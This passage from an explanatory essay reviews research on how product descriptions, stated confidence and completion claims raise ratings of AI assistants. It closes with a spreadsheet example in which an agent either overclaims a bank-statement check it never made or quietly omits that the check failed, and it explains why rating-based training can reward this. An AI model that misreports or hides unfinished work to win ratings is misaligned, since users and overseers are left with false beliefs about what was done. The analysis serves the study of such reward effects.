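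Many users can't check an AI's work, however, and they may be more open to influence than the people in these experiments. Viewers who had just watched a sitcom knew whether they had laughed, yet a rating shown on screen still changed the ratings they gave. A photographer looking at a plausible total doesn't know directly whether the repair worked. If people rely on a system's verdict because they treat it as evidence, the photographer should rely on it more than the viewers did, though the recommender studies didn't test this. An extra half star for a sitcom also does little damage, whereas a high rating for a wrong total rewards the model for its mistake. The recommender studies are a closer comparison for requests such as a poem or a birthday message, where quality is largely a matter of taste.

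The two kinds of system also learn different things from a contaminated rating. Developers train a rating predictor to match the ratings users give, so training rewards a correct prediction of two stars as much as a correct prediction of five. RLHF trains an assistant to produce responses that get high ratings, so it can directly reinforce any wording that raises them.

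## Does describing an AI as more capable improve its ratings?

Companies describe an AI before people use it, through advertisements, product pages and names that mark one model as newer than another. Several research groups have tested whether a more impressive description raises later ratings, and their results conflict. In one widely discussed result, people liked a travel bot better when its introduction compared it to a toddler rather than a trained professional. In most other experiments, the more flattering description raised ratings or made no clear difference.

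### A travel bot introduced as a toddler

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) hired five customer-support workers to play a travel chatbot and let participants believe they were talking to software. Each participant planned a trip from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris and chose a hotel and two flights. The workers searched a small database, gave emotionally neutral replies and admitted when they had no answer. They didn't know how the experimenters had introduced the bot to each participant.

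The introduction was a single sentence saying that the bot was "modeled after" a character. Khadpe and colleagues chose the characters by asking other people to rate them for competence and warmth. The "trained professional travel assistant" scored high on both, while the "shrewd travel executive" was rated competent but cold. The "toddler" was rated warm but not competent, and the "inexperienced teenager" scored low on both. A fifth group read no introduction. The researchers dropped 13 people who suspected the bot was a human and analyzed the remaining 140, about 28 per group.

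| Average on a five-point scale | Low-competence character | High-competence character |
|---|---|---|
| Usability expected beforehand | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to adopt the bot | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Desire to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

Khadpe and colleagues attribute this to the contrast between what people expected and what they experienced. The results fit the idea that exceeding expectations raises ratings better than the idea that disappointment lowers them. On average, both groups found the bot more usable than they had expected, by about half a point for the "professional" and 1.6 points for the toddler and the teenager. The competent characters also hardly raised expectations, since people who read no description already expected a usability of 2.99. Study 1 therefore mainly tests underselling and provides much less evidence about what happens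 when a description promises too much.

The second study had a similar result. Khadpe and colleagues described a bot to five groups of 20 people, using a different warm character for each group. In rising order of competence, the characters were: toddler, middle schooler, young student, recent graduate and trained professional. Intention to adopt averaged 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for the young student, 3.45 for the recent graduate and 3.35 for the professional. Only the toddler's score differed significantly from the others. Another 20 people used the bot with no description and then picked the character that suited it best. On average, they placed it near the recent graduate, so "recent graduate" was roughly accurate and "trained professional" was a mild exaggeration. Intention to adopt was 0.1 points lower with the exaggeration, a difference far too small for groups of 20 to detect.

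Not every measure fell steadily as the character became more competent. Desire to cooperate dropped from 4.50 for the toddler to 3.52 for the middle schooler, but was between 3.82 and 3.95 for the other three characters.

In a third study, another 80 people read one of the original four introductions, without using the bot, and rated how likely they were to try it. The average rating was 2.95 for the competent characters and 1.50 for the others. A company that called its assistant a toddler might please the people who used it, but far fewer people would use it. Those users would also be self-selected, whereas everyone in the first two studies had to use the bot whatever they thought of its introduction.

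Expecting warmth had a different effect. People who expected a warm bot were more willing to cooperate with it (4.23 against 3.85), wrote more words and stayed about four minutes longer. Their intention to adopt it did not differ detectably from the others', and they rated its warmth about the same after using it.

The study's setting limits how far the toddler result generalizes. In 2020, the human typing behind the screen was much better at conversation than the chatbots people knew, so nearly everyone was pleasantly surprised. The conversations were short, and the participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, weren't planning real trips. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day would probably take "modeled after a toddler" as a joke.

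### Reviews, sham AI and better credentials

Khadpe and colleagues cite an experiment by Eeva Raita and Antti Oulasvirta with the opposite result. Before testing an interactive product, some people read a positive review of it and others a negative one, and their later ratings leaned towards the review they had read. As assimilation predicts, people forgave usability problems in a device they had expected to be good, according to *People more likely to enjoy new phone if expectations favorable, study finds* (2010), a news report on the work.

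Later experiments borrowed the placebo from medicine. Researchers told people that an AI was helping them when no AI was running, so any benefit had to come from the description. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) had people unscramble words. They told one group that an AI would choose easier or harder puzzles depending on their mistakes, and another that it would read their stress through the webcam. A third group expected no help. All three got the same puzzles in random order.

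Of the 369 people who took part in the first experiment, 255 passed the checks for attention and effort. Those who believed in the error-based AI expected to do better than the other groups did, and after the puzzles they still rated their performance higher than people without help did. The webcam story had no clear effect before or after the puzzles. People's views of their own performance fell by about the same amount in each group after the puzzles, so using the sham system didn't reduce its initial advantage. The description did not help anyone solve more puzzles.

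In the second experiment, Kosch and colleagues recruited 100 people, kept 75, and had each of them work both with and without the webcam AI. This time, the claim of AI help raised ratings. People rated their performance at 4.31 out of 7 with the AI and 2.93 without it, averaged over ratings from before and after the puzzles, but they solved 61% of the puzzles in both cases. People who do the same task with and without "AI" can easily guess which version ought to feel better, and that may explain some of the difference.

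In both experiments, people rated their own performance, not their satisfaction with an assistant. A user who thinks a session went well may not credit the software.

von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, did ask about the product. They gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse, and for two of three rounds of clicking on targets they claimed that AI was steadying the cursor. Expected performance rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 out of 7. Usability ratings didn't follow. They averaged 83 out of 100 for the plain mouse, 83 for the first AI story and 73 for the second, more elaborate one, in which a fake sensor read the user's pulse. The drop to 73 was not statistically clear, and resting a hand on a sensor may simply have been a nuisance. In interviews, though, several students called the first AI mouse smoother or faster.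 The claim changed how they talked about the mouse without changing the score they gave it.

People seem harder to convince with negative descriptions of an AI than with positive ones. In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) told some people that an AI had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed, and told others the opposite. Again, there was no AI. The 64 participants had to recognise letters that flashed on a screen. They expected to do better with the AI on, and the negative description did not detectably lower that expectation. Usability scores were 65 out of 100 after the negative description and 68 after the positive one, which was not a detectable difference. In an online follow-up, 90 people all read the negative description, and even those who had to pass a quiz on it still expected the AI to help a little overall.

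The experiment did not test whether low expectations matter, because the description failed to create them. Only 27 of the 64 participants fully believed that an AI was present, which would also have reduced any difference.

Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues found similar resistance with a chatbot for mental health support. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, they told each of 310 people that the bot cared about them, had no motives, or meant to manipulate them. Of those told that it cared, 88% believed the description, compared with 44% of those told that it was manipulative. The people told that it cared also rated its advice higher. Half of each group talked to GPT-3, an early large language model, and half to ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s. The effects were larger with GPT-3.

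But the conversations differed even though the bots were the same. People who thought the bot was caring wrote to it more positively, the bot responded in kind, and both became more positive as they talked. So part of the increase in ratings may reflect replies that really were more pleasant or more useful. In the notation used for the repaired spreadsheet, changing the description s also changed the answer a, so the gap in ratings is not pure contamination. Earlier research on expectations rarely had this problem, because products like films and pens can't respond to a customer's mood.

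Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, controlled the output more tightly. They held mock job interviews with 42 computer science students. Researchers scored each answer for conciseness and anxiety and attached advice, but the students thought an AI had done this. Half the students read that a graduate student had built a "basic" model from 150 interview transcripts, and the other half read that Meta had built an "advanced" one trained on 63 million news articles.

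The students who read about the advanced model agreed more with its scores and advice, moved their own earlier scores further towards the model's, and were more willing to apply its suggestions. Neither their trust in the system nor their willingness to use it again was significantly higher, but with 21 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. A label can evidently make people more likely to accept an AI's output without much improving their overall opinion of the AI. Developers collect ratings of both kinds, since a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer is closer to a measure of agreement, while a satisfaction survey is closer to a measure of overall opinion.

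### The same language model under a better name

The closest test for current assistants is *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 162 people each read a product page for a GPT or Claude model, which gave its release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of them then worked with the model on the page, a third with a weaker one (such as GPT-3.5 after reading about GPT-5) and a third with a stronger one. Everyone used their model to recreate a picture, write a message to an employer and invent funny phrases to fit sets of letters.

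Before starting the three tasks, people given an oversold model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while those given an undersold one rated it at 4.79. The gap in expected usefulness and ease of use was smaller, at 4.21 against 3.96 out of 5. After the tasks, the first group lowered its ratings and the second raised them, but Morabito and colleagues report that the gap didn't fully close.

The design may understate the effect of the page. The best model in each family can't be oversold and the worst can't be undersold, so people with oversold models were using weaker ones on average. If they still had a lead at the end, they had it despite that disadvantage.

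Ratings rose most during the session among people who said the model had exceeded their expectations or who had grown more confident in working with it. The change in ratings had no clear relation to the quality of the finished work. Morabito and colleagues go somewhat too far in concluding that users rate "the pitch, not the product". An AI judge, GPT-5, graded the work, and its scores agreed only loosely with those of human graders, who also agreed only loosely with one another. Quality could therefore matter a good deal without a clear relation appearing in these scores. Answers about expectations may also largely measure liking, as in the older surveys on disconfirmation.

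Undersold models' ratings rose over the session, but they started lower, so the rise alone doesn't show that modesty is the better strategy.

The page's description of the model also affected how people worked, most of all on the last and most open-ended task. Users of oversold models sent more, shorter messages and submitted phrases closer to the model's wording. Users of undersold models wrote longer messages and built more on the model's suggestions. The quality of the results depended on which model people actually used, not on how the page described it.

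### What could explain the conflict

| Experiment | What people used | More favourable description | What they rated afterwards | Effect of that description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khadpe and colleagues | Travel chat with a hidden human | Competent adult instead of toddler or teenager | Usability, intention to adopt | Lower |
| Raita and Oulasvirta | Interactive device | Positive review instead of negative | Usability | Higher |
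| Kosch and colleagues | Word puzzles, no real AI | AI help instead of none | Their own performance | Higher in two of three comparisons |
| Kloft and colleagues | Letter recognition, no real AI | AI that helps instead of harms | Usability, their own performance | No clear difference |
| von Felten and colleagues | Ordinary mouse | AI steering instead of none | Usability, workload | No clear difference |
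| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | Mental health chatbot | Caring instead of manipulative | Quality of advice | Higher |
| Chu and colleagues | Feedback on an interview | "Advanced" instead of "basic" | Agreement, trust | Higher agreement, no clear difference in trust |
| Morabito and colleagues | GPT and Claude models | Stronger model instead of weaker | Usefulness, intelligence | Higher, by less after use |

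The most likely explanation is how far each description was from the truth. "Toddler" is far below a human travel agent, while most of the other descriptions were believable. Assimilation-contrast theory would then predict unusually high ratings for the toddler, and would expect believable descriptions to move ratings towards what they described. Michalco and colleagues found a similar pattern in *An exploration of the relation between expectations and user experience* (2015), in which people played an online game after reading a review. Players' ratings moved towards their expectations when the game matched them. According to Kosch and colleagues' summary, ratings moved away from expectations when the game didn't match them, and players who had read praise of a dull game rated it even lower.

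The theory also predicts a rise in the middle of the curve, but the travel bot's adoption scores drift down from the young student to the professional. The cooperation scores rise a little after the middle schooler, but with 20 people per character, neither trend is strong evidence.

How easily people could check the AI's work explains some of the other results. Students know how a mouse should feel, and the AI label didn't change their ratings. The description had more influence on interview feedback and mental health advice, which are hard to verify. In the experiment with GPT and Claude models, the page mattered most on the task with no right answer, but that task always came last, so the effect might have built up over time instead. The first puzzle experiment doesn't fit this explanation, because the story that worked was the one people could have tested by making a mistake and watching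 what came next. Apparently they didn't test it, since they judged the next puzzles to be adapted when they were random.

Being able to check how well a system works can remove the effect of its description on users' ratings, as seems to have happened with the mouse. But this alone can't explain why the effect was reversed for the travel bot.

The results also depend on what people rated. Part of the cooperation score came from the question "How likely would you be to help this AI?", and most people would rather help a toddler than a shrewd executive, whatever they think of the service. Dimofte and Johansson's doubt about worded scales applies to the usability questions, since people may have held a toddler to a lower standard of "easy to use" than a professional. The gap in intention to adopt was one of the largest, and it is harder to explain in either of these ways.

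Two of the disagreements are only apparent. Describing a chatbot as caring presents it as warm, not more capable, and Khadpe and colleagues also found that warmth in a description helped where it made any difference. The reversal applies only to competence, and it depends on a few dozen people who were told that a skilled human was a toddler or a teenager. The experiment with GPT and Claude models is a better guide to today's assistants, whose companies might describe them as somewhat better than they are, and it suggests a modest gain that shrinks with use.

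### When the AI describes itself

In all the experiments in the table, the description came from an experimenter, a reviewer or a product page, not from the system itself. The participants had little reason to doubt it. Users might discount an assistant's own claim, such as "I'm an expert in tax law", as they would a salesman's, but they might not if they think software has nothing to gain.

A model that calls itself brilliant can seem vain, and one that admits a weakness can seem honest. Praise on a product page doesn't reflect on the model's manners in this way. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) offers some evidence that it matters who is speaking. When a social chatbot had given wrong information, people found it more trustworthy and more expert if it corrected itself than if a second, expert chatbot or a web page did so. It made almost no difference which of the two outside sources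 gave the correction. Participants took the self-correction as a sign that the chatbot was honest and able to learn. However, the chatbot was making a modest statement about a single mistake, so the result doesn't show how people respond to a boast.

A direct test would keep the help identical and vary only what the model says about its own competence. The closest experiments from 2025 and 2026 each lack part of this design. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) varied a language model's competence across three levels.

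*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* reports that perceived competence rose by about 2.5 points between the model's lowest and middle levels of competence, but by only 0.5 between the middle and highest. A more competent model probably also gives better help, and the effect of seeming competent can't be separated from the effect of that help here. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), a chatbot displayed expert-style "thinking" before it replied. Some users said this gave them confidence in it, while others felt it didn't care about them.

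*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) comes closest to the method needed to answer this question. In its greeting, the chatbot told some people that it would remember the conversation and others that it wouldn't. The same design would work for competence, with "I'm very good at this" in one greeting and "I'm still learning" in the other. In 2020, Khadpe and colleagues similarly proposed a bot that attracts users with a competent image and then lowers their expectations in its first messages, but they didn't test it.

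Until someone tests self-descriptions directly, the results for product pages are only a rough guide to how a model's own words affect its ratings. In an A/B test, both groups have normally seen the same advertisements and product name, so any effects of these on the ratings largely cancel out. Arena hides the models' names until people have voted, which removes much of the influence of reputation. Neither method removes the effect of what a model writes about itself. If the new version introduces itself as an expert and the old one doesn't, any effect of that sentence is included in the measured difference between their ratings.

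## Do people rate confident answers higher?

Most of an assistant's answers don't claim expertise, but nearly all convey some confidence, if only by not mentioning doubt. In experiments with human advisers and with language models, people usually think less of an answer when the speaker admits to being unsure. The evidence that insisting on being right improves their opinion of the answer is much weaker.

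### Human advisers

Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of treating a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested it by having college students compare two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chance that various stocks would go up. One adviser's estimates were moderate and fairly well calibrated, while the other's were extreme and overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

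The heuristic affects what people believe about an adviser's record as well as whom they like. If one adviser gives a stock a 60% chance of rising, another gives it 95%, and it rises, both made the right call. But in the third experiment, an adviser's confidence influenced how many right calls the students thought the adviser had made. A confident assistant could benefit in the same way if users overestimated how often it was right.

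Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tested separately how people react to advisers who sound unsure and to advice that contains uncertainty. In 11 studies, 4,806 participants predicted uncertain events after receiving advice. Some of the studies used sports games due to be played that day (Chicago Booth Review, *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, 2020). Some advisers said that the Chicago Cubs would win, while others began with "I am not sure, but I think". Participants rated the unsure advisers lower. They did not rate advisers lower for giving the Cubs a 57% chance, calling them "more likely" to win, or predicting a range of points. When participants had to choose between two advisers, most picked the one whose advice contained uncertainty. The exception was "probably", which people disliked from an otherwise confident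 adviser.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later found a similar pattern in people's decisions. In all but one of a set of studies, adding a confidence interval to a numerical forecast made people more likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own, though the increase was not always statistically significant.

These results may not carry over to much of what people ask of an AI. Nobody can know the result of a baseball game in advance, so an adviser who gives the Cubs a 57% chance seems to have worked out the odds. But a repaired formula is already either right or wrong, so "There is a 57% chance that this is fixed" describes only the limits of the assistant's knowledge. Users might react to it much as they react to "I'm not sure".

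People who accept probabilities may still prefer bold ones, as the students did with the two financial advisers. How much boldness people prefer seems to depend on the listener, but researchers disagree about which listeners prefer caution. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* finds that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, but Price and Stone found some sign that students who enjoy effortful thinking leaned towards the overconfident adviser.

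According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, advisers can also appear more expert by varying their confidence from one prediction to the next, even if this lowers their average confidence. An assistant that is 95% sure of 60 repairs and only slightly more than 50% sure of 40 others might therefore seem more expert, but only to users who see many of its answers.

### When an assertive tone hides mistakes

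Developers learn much of what they know about answer quality from paid annotators, and a confident tone may affect how many errors those annotators notice. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They instructed the models to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" for some outputs and "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" for others. Annotators couldn't see these instructions. One group of crowdworkers scored the outputs' overall quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated their assertiveness.

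Changing a model's tone can also change how many mistakes it makes, so Hosking and colleagues checked 300 outputs for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers found, more of them in assertive outputs and fewer in cautious ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious outputs than in outputs written without instructions about tone, apparently because the cautious ones were shorter and made fewer claims. But the crowdworkers thought the cautious outputs contained more factual errors.

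Hosking and colleagues' checks only estimate the true error rate, and they acknowledge that their own ratings may be biased. The instructions also changed more than tone, since the cautious one raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and they had to leave refusals out of the comparison of errors.

The evidence that assertiveness raises overall ratings is weaker. Assertiveness and quality scores correlated strongly (0.68), but Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell which causes which. Annotators may like assertive answers, or they may describe an answer they already like as assertive. An earlier part of the study shows that one impression can affect another. When annotators saw an output that belonged to a different request, they correctly marked it as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although the mismatch didn't affect whether its statements were true.

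Comparing ratings across the tone instructions avoids some of this problem, because the researchers chose the tone. The cautious outputs received the lowest quality ratings, while the assertive ones scored only slightly higher than those written with no tone instruction. Most of the difference between cautious and assertive outputs may therefore come from annotators disliking caution.

### Punishing doubt and rewarding emphasis

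"People punish hedging" and "people reward boasting" are separate claims, and testing them takes three versions of the same answer: a hedged one, a plain one and an emphatic one. With R(a, s) again standing for the average rating of answer a when it comes with wording s, the two effects are

Penalty for hedging = R(a, plain) − R(a, hedged)

Reward for emphasis = R(a, emphatic) − R(a, plain)

If an experiment compares only emphatic and hedged answers, the difference in ratings combines the effect of emphasis with the penalty for hedging. Emphatic answers can therefore be rated higher than hedged ones even if emphasis has no effect or lowers ratings compared with a plain answer, as long as hedging lowers them more.

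In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave an openly available reward model questions about capital cities, with phrases such as "I think it's" as the replies, and recorded its scores.

| Wording of the reply | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 |
| Emphatic, such as "I'm 100% certain it's" | 0.82 |
| Hedged, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | −1.86 |

The reward model scored plain replies 3.21 points higher than emphatic ones and 5.89 points higher than hedged ones. Comments expressing confidence lowered the score, and comments expressing doubt lowered it more, so emphatic replies scored 2.68 points higher than hedged ones.

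Zhou and colleagues then examined preference datasets used to train the reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and emphatic phrases appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 8% less often than emphatic ones and 9% less often than plain ones, and they chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones. So the annotators had no preference for emphasis, and the reward model seems to have exaggerated their mild preferences. If its scores follow the usual convention, in which a gap of d points corresponds to a predicted preference of 1/(1 + e^−d), a gap of 3.21 implies that people would choose the plain reply about 96% of the time. However, the reward model was scoring bare phrases, which are unlike the full answers it was trained on.

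The texts differed in content as well as wording, so the annotators may also have rejected hedged texts because their answers were worse. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models from 2023 to answer multiple-choice questions and express their certainty, 53% of the emphatic answers were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. Random guessing would have been correct 25% of the time.

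Saying "I'm certain it's" instead of "It's" may add little because people already read a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities, along with only the first words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up later. People relied on emphatic openings nearly 90% of the time, plain openings about as often, and hedged openings only about 10% of the time.

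The way to look for overconfidence in a model depends on whether people reward boasting or only punish doubt. If they reward boasting, training on their ratings should produce more phrases like "definitely fixed", which are easy to search for. If they only punish doubt, training will mainly remove warnings, and a search for boastful language will miss the change. For example, the note "Extended the total to row 52" contains no boast, but it leaves out a useful warning, "I haven't checked whether all the amounts are stored as numbers", which would have led the photographer to row 47.

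### Belief, reliance and satisfaction

A user can believe an answer, act on it and be pleased with the assistant, but none of these guarantees the others. For example, a user might doubt a total the assistant calculated but file it anyway because the deadline is today, or might be annoyed by a warning that prevented a mistake. Researchers often use "trust" for all three. Most experiments on stated confidence measure whether people believe or rely on an answer, whereas a thumbs-up is closer to a measure of satisfaction.

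In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. In the main experiment, with 179 participants, each answer included "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Each step up in stated confidence raised people's estimates. Because every answer included one of these phrases, the experiment can't show how much hedging lowered the estimates and how much emphasis raised them.

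The same experiment varied length. With GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34. A third version gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words. People believed the long explanations most and the bare answers least, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a participant gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, where 0.5 is chance. Longer answers also tend to win pairwise comparisons, and this result suggests that may be because people take length as evidence that an answer is correct.

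Steyvers and colleagues also selected the cases in which the confidence in the wording matched the model's internal probability for its answer. In those cases, people estimated more accurately how likely an answer was to be correct and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Doubtful wording can alert people that an answer may be wrong, but they need another source to find the correct one.

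*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) measured belief, reliance and something closer to a rating in one experiment. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine that was right about four of them. One group saw plain answers. Two other groups saw the same answers with a hedge at the start of a randomly chosen half. The hedge was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems").

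| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers, out of 5 | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy, out of 5 | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Wish to use the AI, out of 5 | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Participants' answers that were correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges clearly lowered agreement, confidence in the answers and the wish to use the system, but clearly raised the number of questions people got right. Impersonal hedges made no clear difference to any measure. Neither kind detectably changed the belief that the system was trustworthy, so a developer who asked users only about trust would have missed the substantial drop that first-person hedges caused in their wish to keep using the assistant.

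People were therefore less keen to use the version that left them better informed. This is close to the problem developers face with ratings, because the answers differed only in their hedges. But the hedges were random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They helped because the system was wrong half the time, so extra suspicion was likely to be useful. If a system were right 95% of the time, random hedges would probably do more harm than good, and users would be right to dislike them.

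The difference between the two hedges fits Gaertig and Simmons's results for human advisers. "It's not clear" describes the question as uncertain, while "I'm not sure" describes the speaker as uncertain, and people were clearly less willing to use the system that said "I'm not sure." An assistant might be able to warn users with less harm to its ratings by describing what is uncertain about the task. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, though, the impersonal hedge also protected people less from wrong answers, as far as one can tell from the data.

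Showing uncertainty as numbers or colours has different effects. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) adapted the medical questions for an experiment with 192 people. All of them saw the same answers from GPT-4o mini, released in 2024. One group saw no information about uncertainty. Each of the others saw either a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or coloured highlights on the words the model had been least certain to produce.

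The most detailed display, which highlighted words, did not make people the most cautious. They agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% when no uncertainty was shown. Scores for each step didn't change how often people agreed, but people checked less. They clicked a link on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores let people judge the answer without leaving the page. That would be a benefit if the scores were reliable, but none of the displays improved people's accuracy.

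None of the displays detectably changed people's confidence in the AI's answers or their opinion of the system afterwards. This is mildly encouraging for developers who want to show uncertainty without losing users' approval, although a moderate effect could have gone undetected in groups of 48. The displays also differed in layout and in how the model produced the scores, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences.

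*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which users found empty explanations just as satisfying as ones they could act on, so satisfaction can't be inferred from usefulness. The paper's own experiments didn't measure satisfaction. They used two AI models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of human readers to judge forecasts of a household's electricity use. Written explanations raised the confidence the models reported but didn't make them more accurate. Based on a control with uninformative text, Lukassen and colleagues attribute the increase to the mere presence of text. Because the judges were models, the result is a warning for developers who use models as raters, not direct evidence about people.

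### Does stated confidence carry information?

If confident answers are more often correct, users who can't check an answer have good reason to rate confident ones higher. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of 2023 models, emphatic answers were correct more often than hedged ones, by 21 percentage points. People's reliance on the two kinds of wording differed by much more, about 80 points. The two figures come from different questions, and when people must choose either to rely on an answer or not, a small difference in belief can produce a large difference in behaviour. Even so, a user who relied on every emphatic answer from those models would have been wrong almost half the time.

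The tone of a model's ordinary prose may be a poorer guide to its certainty than the phrases it produces when asked how certain it is. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 models judge whether political statements were true and explain why. The researchers compared how assertive the explanations sounded with an estimate of the models' internal certainty, and found only a weak relationship. When the models were least certain, their explanations still sounded much surer than they should have.

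Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested eight models, including newer ones such as Gemma 4 and a preview of Gemini Flash 3. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence. Later, it saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". Kumaran could then compare how well the confidence rating predicted whether the answer was correct with how well it predicted whether the model would give that answer to the user.

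For the four models that answered without a reasoning stage, stated confidence was only a modest guide to correctness. The chance that a right answer had a higher confidence rating than a wrong one ranged from 0.51 to 0.68, depending on the model, the questions and the format of the rating. The models' internal probabilities for their answers, which users don't normally see, were a better guide, at 0.62 to 0.80. On one set of questions, Gemma 4 rated its confidence at 100 out of 100 more than 98% of the time, so users could learn almost nothing from the rating about whether an answer was correct.

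Stated confidence predicted whether the model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, by an average of 0.16 on a scale from 0.5 to 1. This may be because the model withholds every answer below a certain level of confidence. Its confidence would then predict the decision very well, even if it were an honest but rough estimate of correctness.

To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the internal probabilities predicted. For the models without a reasoning stage, what remained still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer (median 0.64), but it predicted whether the answer was correct no better than chance (median 0.49). Stated confidence therefore seems to combine some evidence about the answer with a readiness to commit to it that is unrelated to whether it is right. A user who hears "I'm 90% sure" is likely to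 take it as a statement about the answer and give the model credit for both the evidence and the readiness to commit.

The results don't justify ignoring stated confidence altogether. All eight models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, so even their willingness to answer gave some information about whether they were correct. In the models that reason before answering, stated confidence predicted correctness better than the internal probabilities in four of seven comparisons, probably because a probability taken at a single point misses much of the uncertainty in a long chain of reasoning. Kumaran asked for confidence in a separate step, and a phrase such as "This fixes the error" in an ordinary answer could be more or less informative than a rating given on request.

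People can learn to judge when to rely on an AI by how confident it sounds, if its confidence matches its accuracy. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, an AI was emphatic when it was right and hedged when it was wrong, and people found out after each question whether they had been right to rely on it. After about 20 questions, they relied on 99% of the emphatic answers and about 1% of the hedged ones. Users of real assistants seldom get feedback this quickly.

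## Do claims about effort and finished work raise ratings?

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as opening files, running programs or searching the web, and then writes a summary of what it did. Users often read the summary first and may rate the job before inspecting the work, if they inspect it at all, whereas someone who rates a short answer has at least read it. If an agent has changed forty files, few users will want to read them all, because they handed over the job to save that time.

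### Three reports on one spreadsheet

Suppose the photographer also uploads a bank statement and asks the assistant to check the repaired total against it. The assistant extends the formula to row 52 as before, but the statement won't open, so it can't make the comparison. The total is still slightly too low because of the amount in row 47. The assistant could return this file with any of three reports.

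| The assistant's report | Is every sentence true? | Does the photographer learn that the check is missing? |
|---|---|---|
| "I extended the total to row 52. I couldn't open the bank statement, so I haven't checked the total against it." | Yes | Yes |
| "I extended the total to row 52, and it matches your bank statement." | No | No |
| "I extended the total to row 52." | Yes | No |

The honest report would probably prompt the photographer to make the comparison, which would reveal that an expense is missing. The overclaiming report gives the photographer no reason to make it. The shortest report contains nothing false, but the photographer asked for the check and will probably assume it happened. A developer who searched agents' reports for false statements would find the overclaim but miss the omission, although both leave the photographer with the same wrong belief.

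The honest report may well get the lowest rating, and to some extent it should. The photographer asked for two things and received one, so a lower score is accurate, and the other two reports would get higher scores only because they hide the missing part. This affects how we measure contamination. When the assistant had merely been asked to repair the file, a bare note was a reasonable baseline. Here the bare note is itself misleading, and using it as the baseline would make the omission look harmless and the honest report look like a mistake. The better comparison is

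R(a, omission) − R(a, honest report)

where a is the same faulty file in both cases.

If people react to completion claims as they do to stated confidence, leaving out the obstacle could raise ratings almost as much as overclaiming. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on plain answers about as often as on emphatic ones. The omission would then be the safer way to get a high rating, because the photographer couldn't point to a false sentence if the problem came to light later.

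### What OpenAI found in its agents' reports

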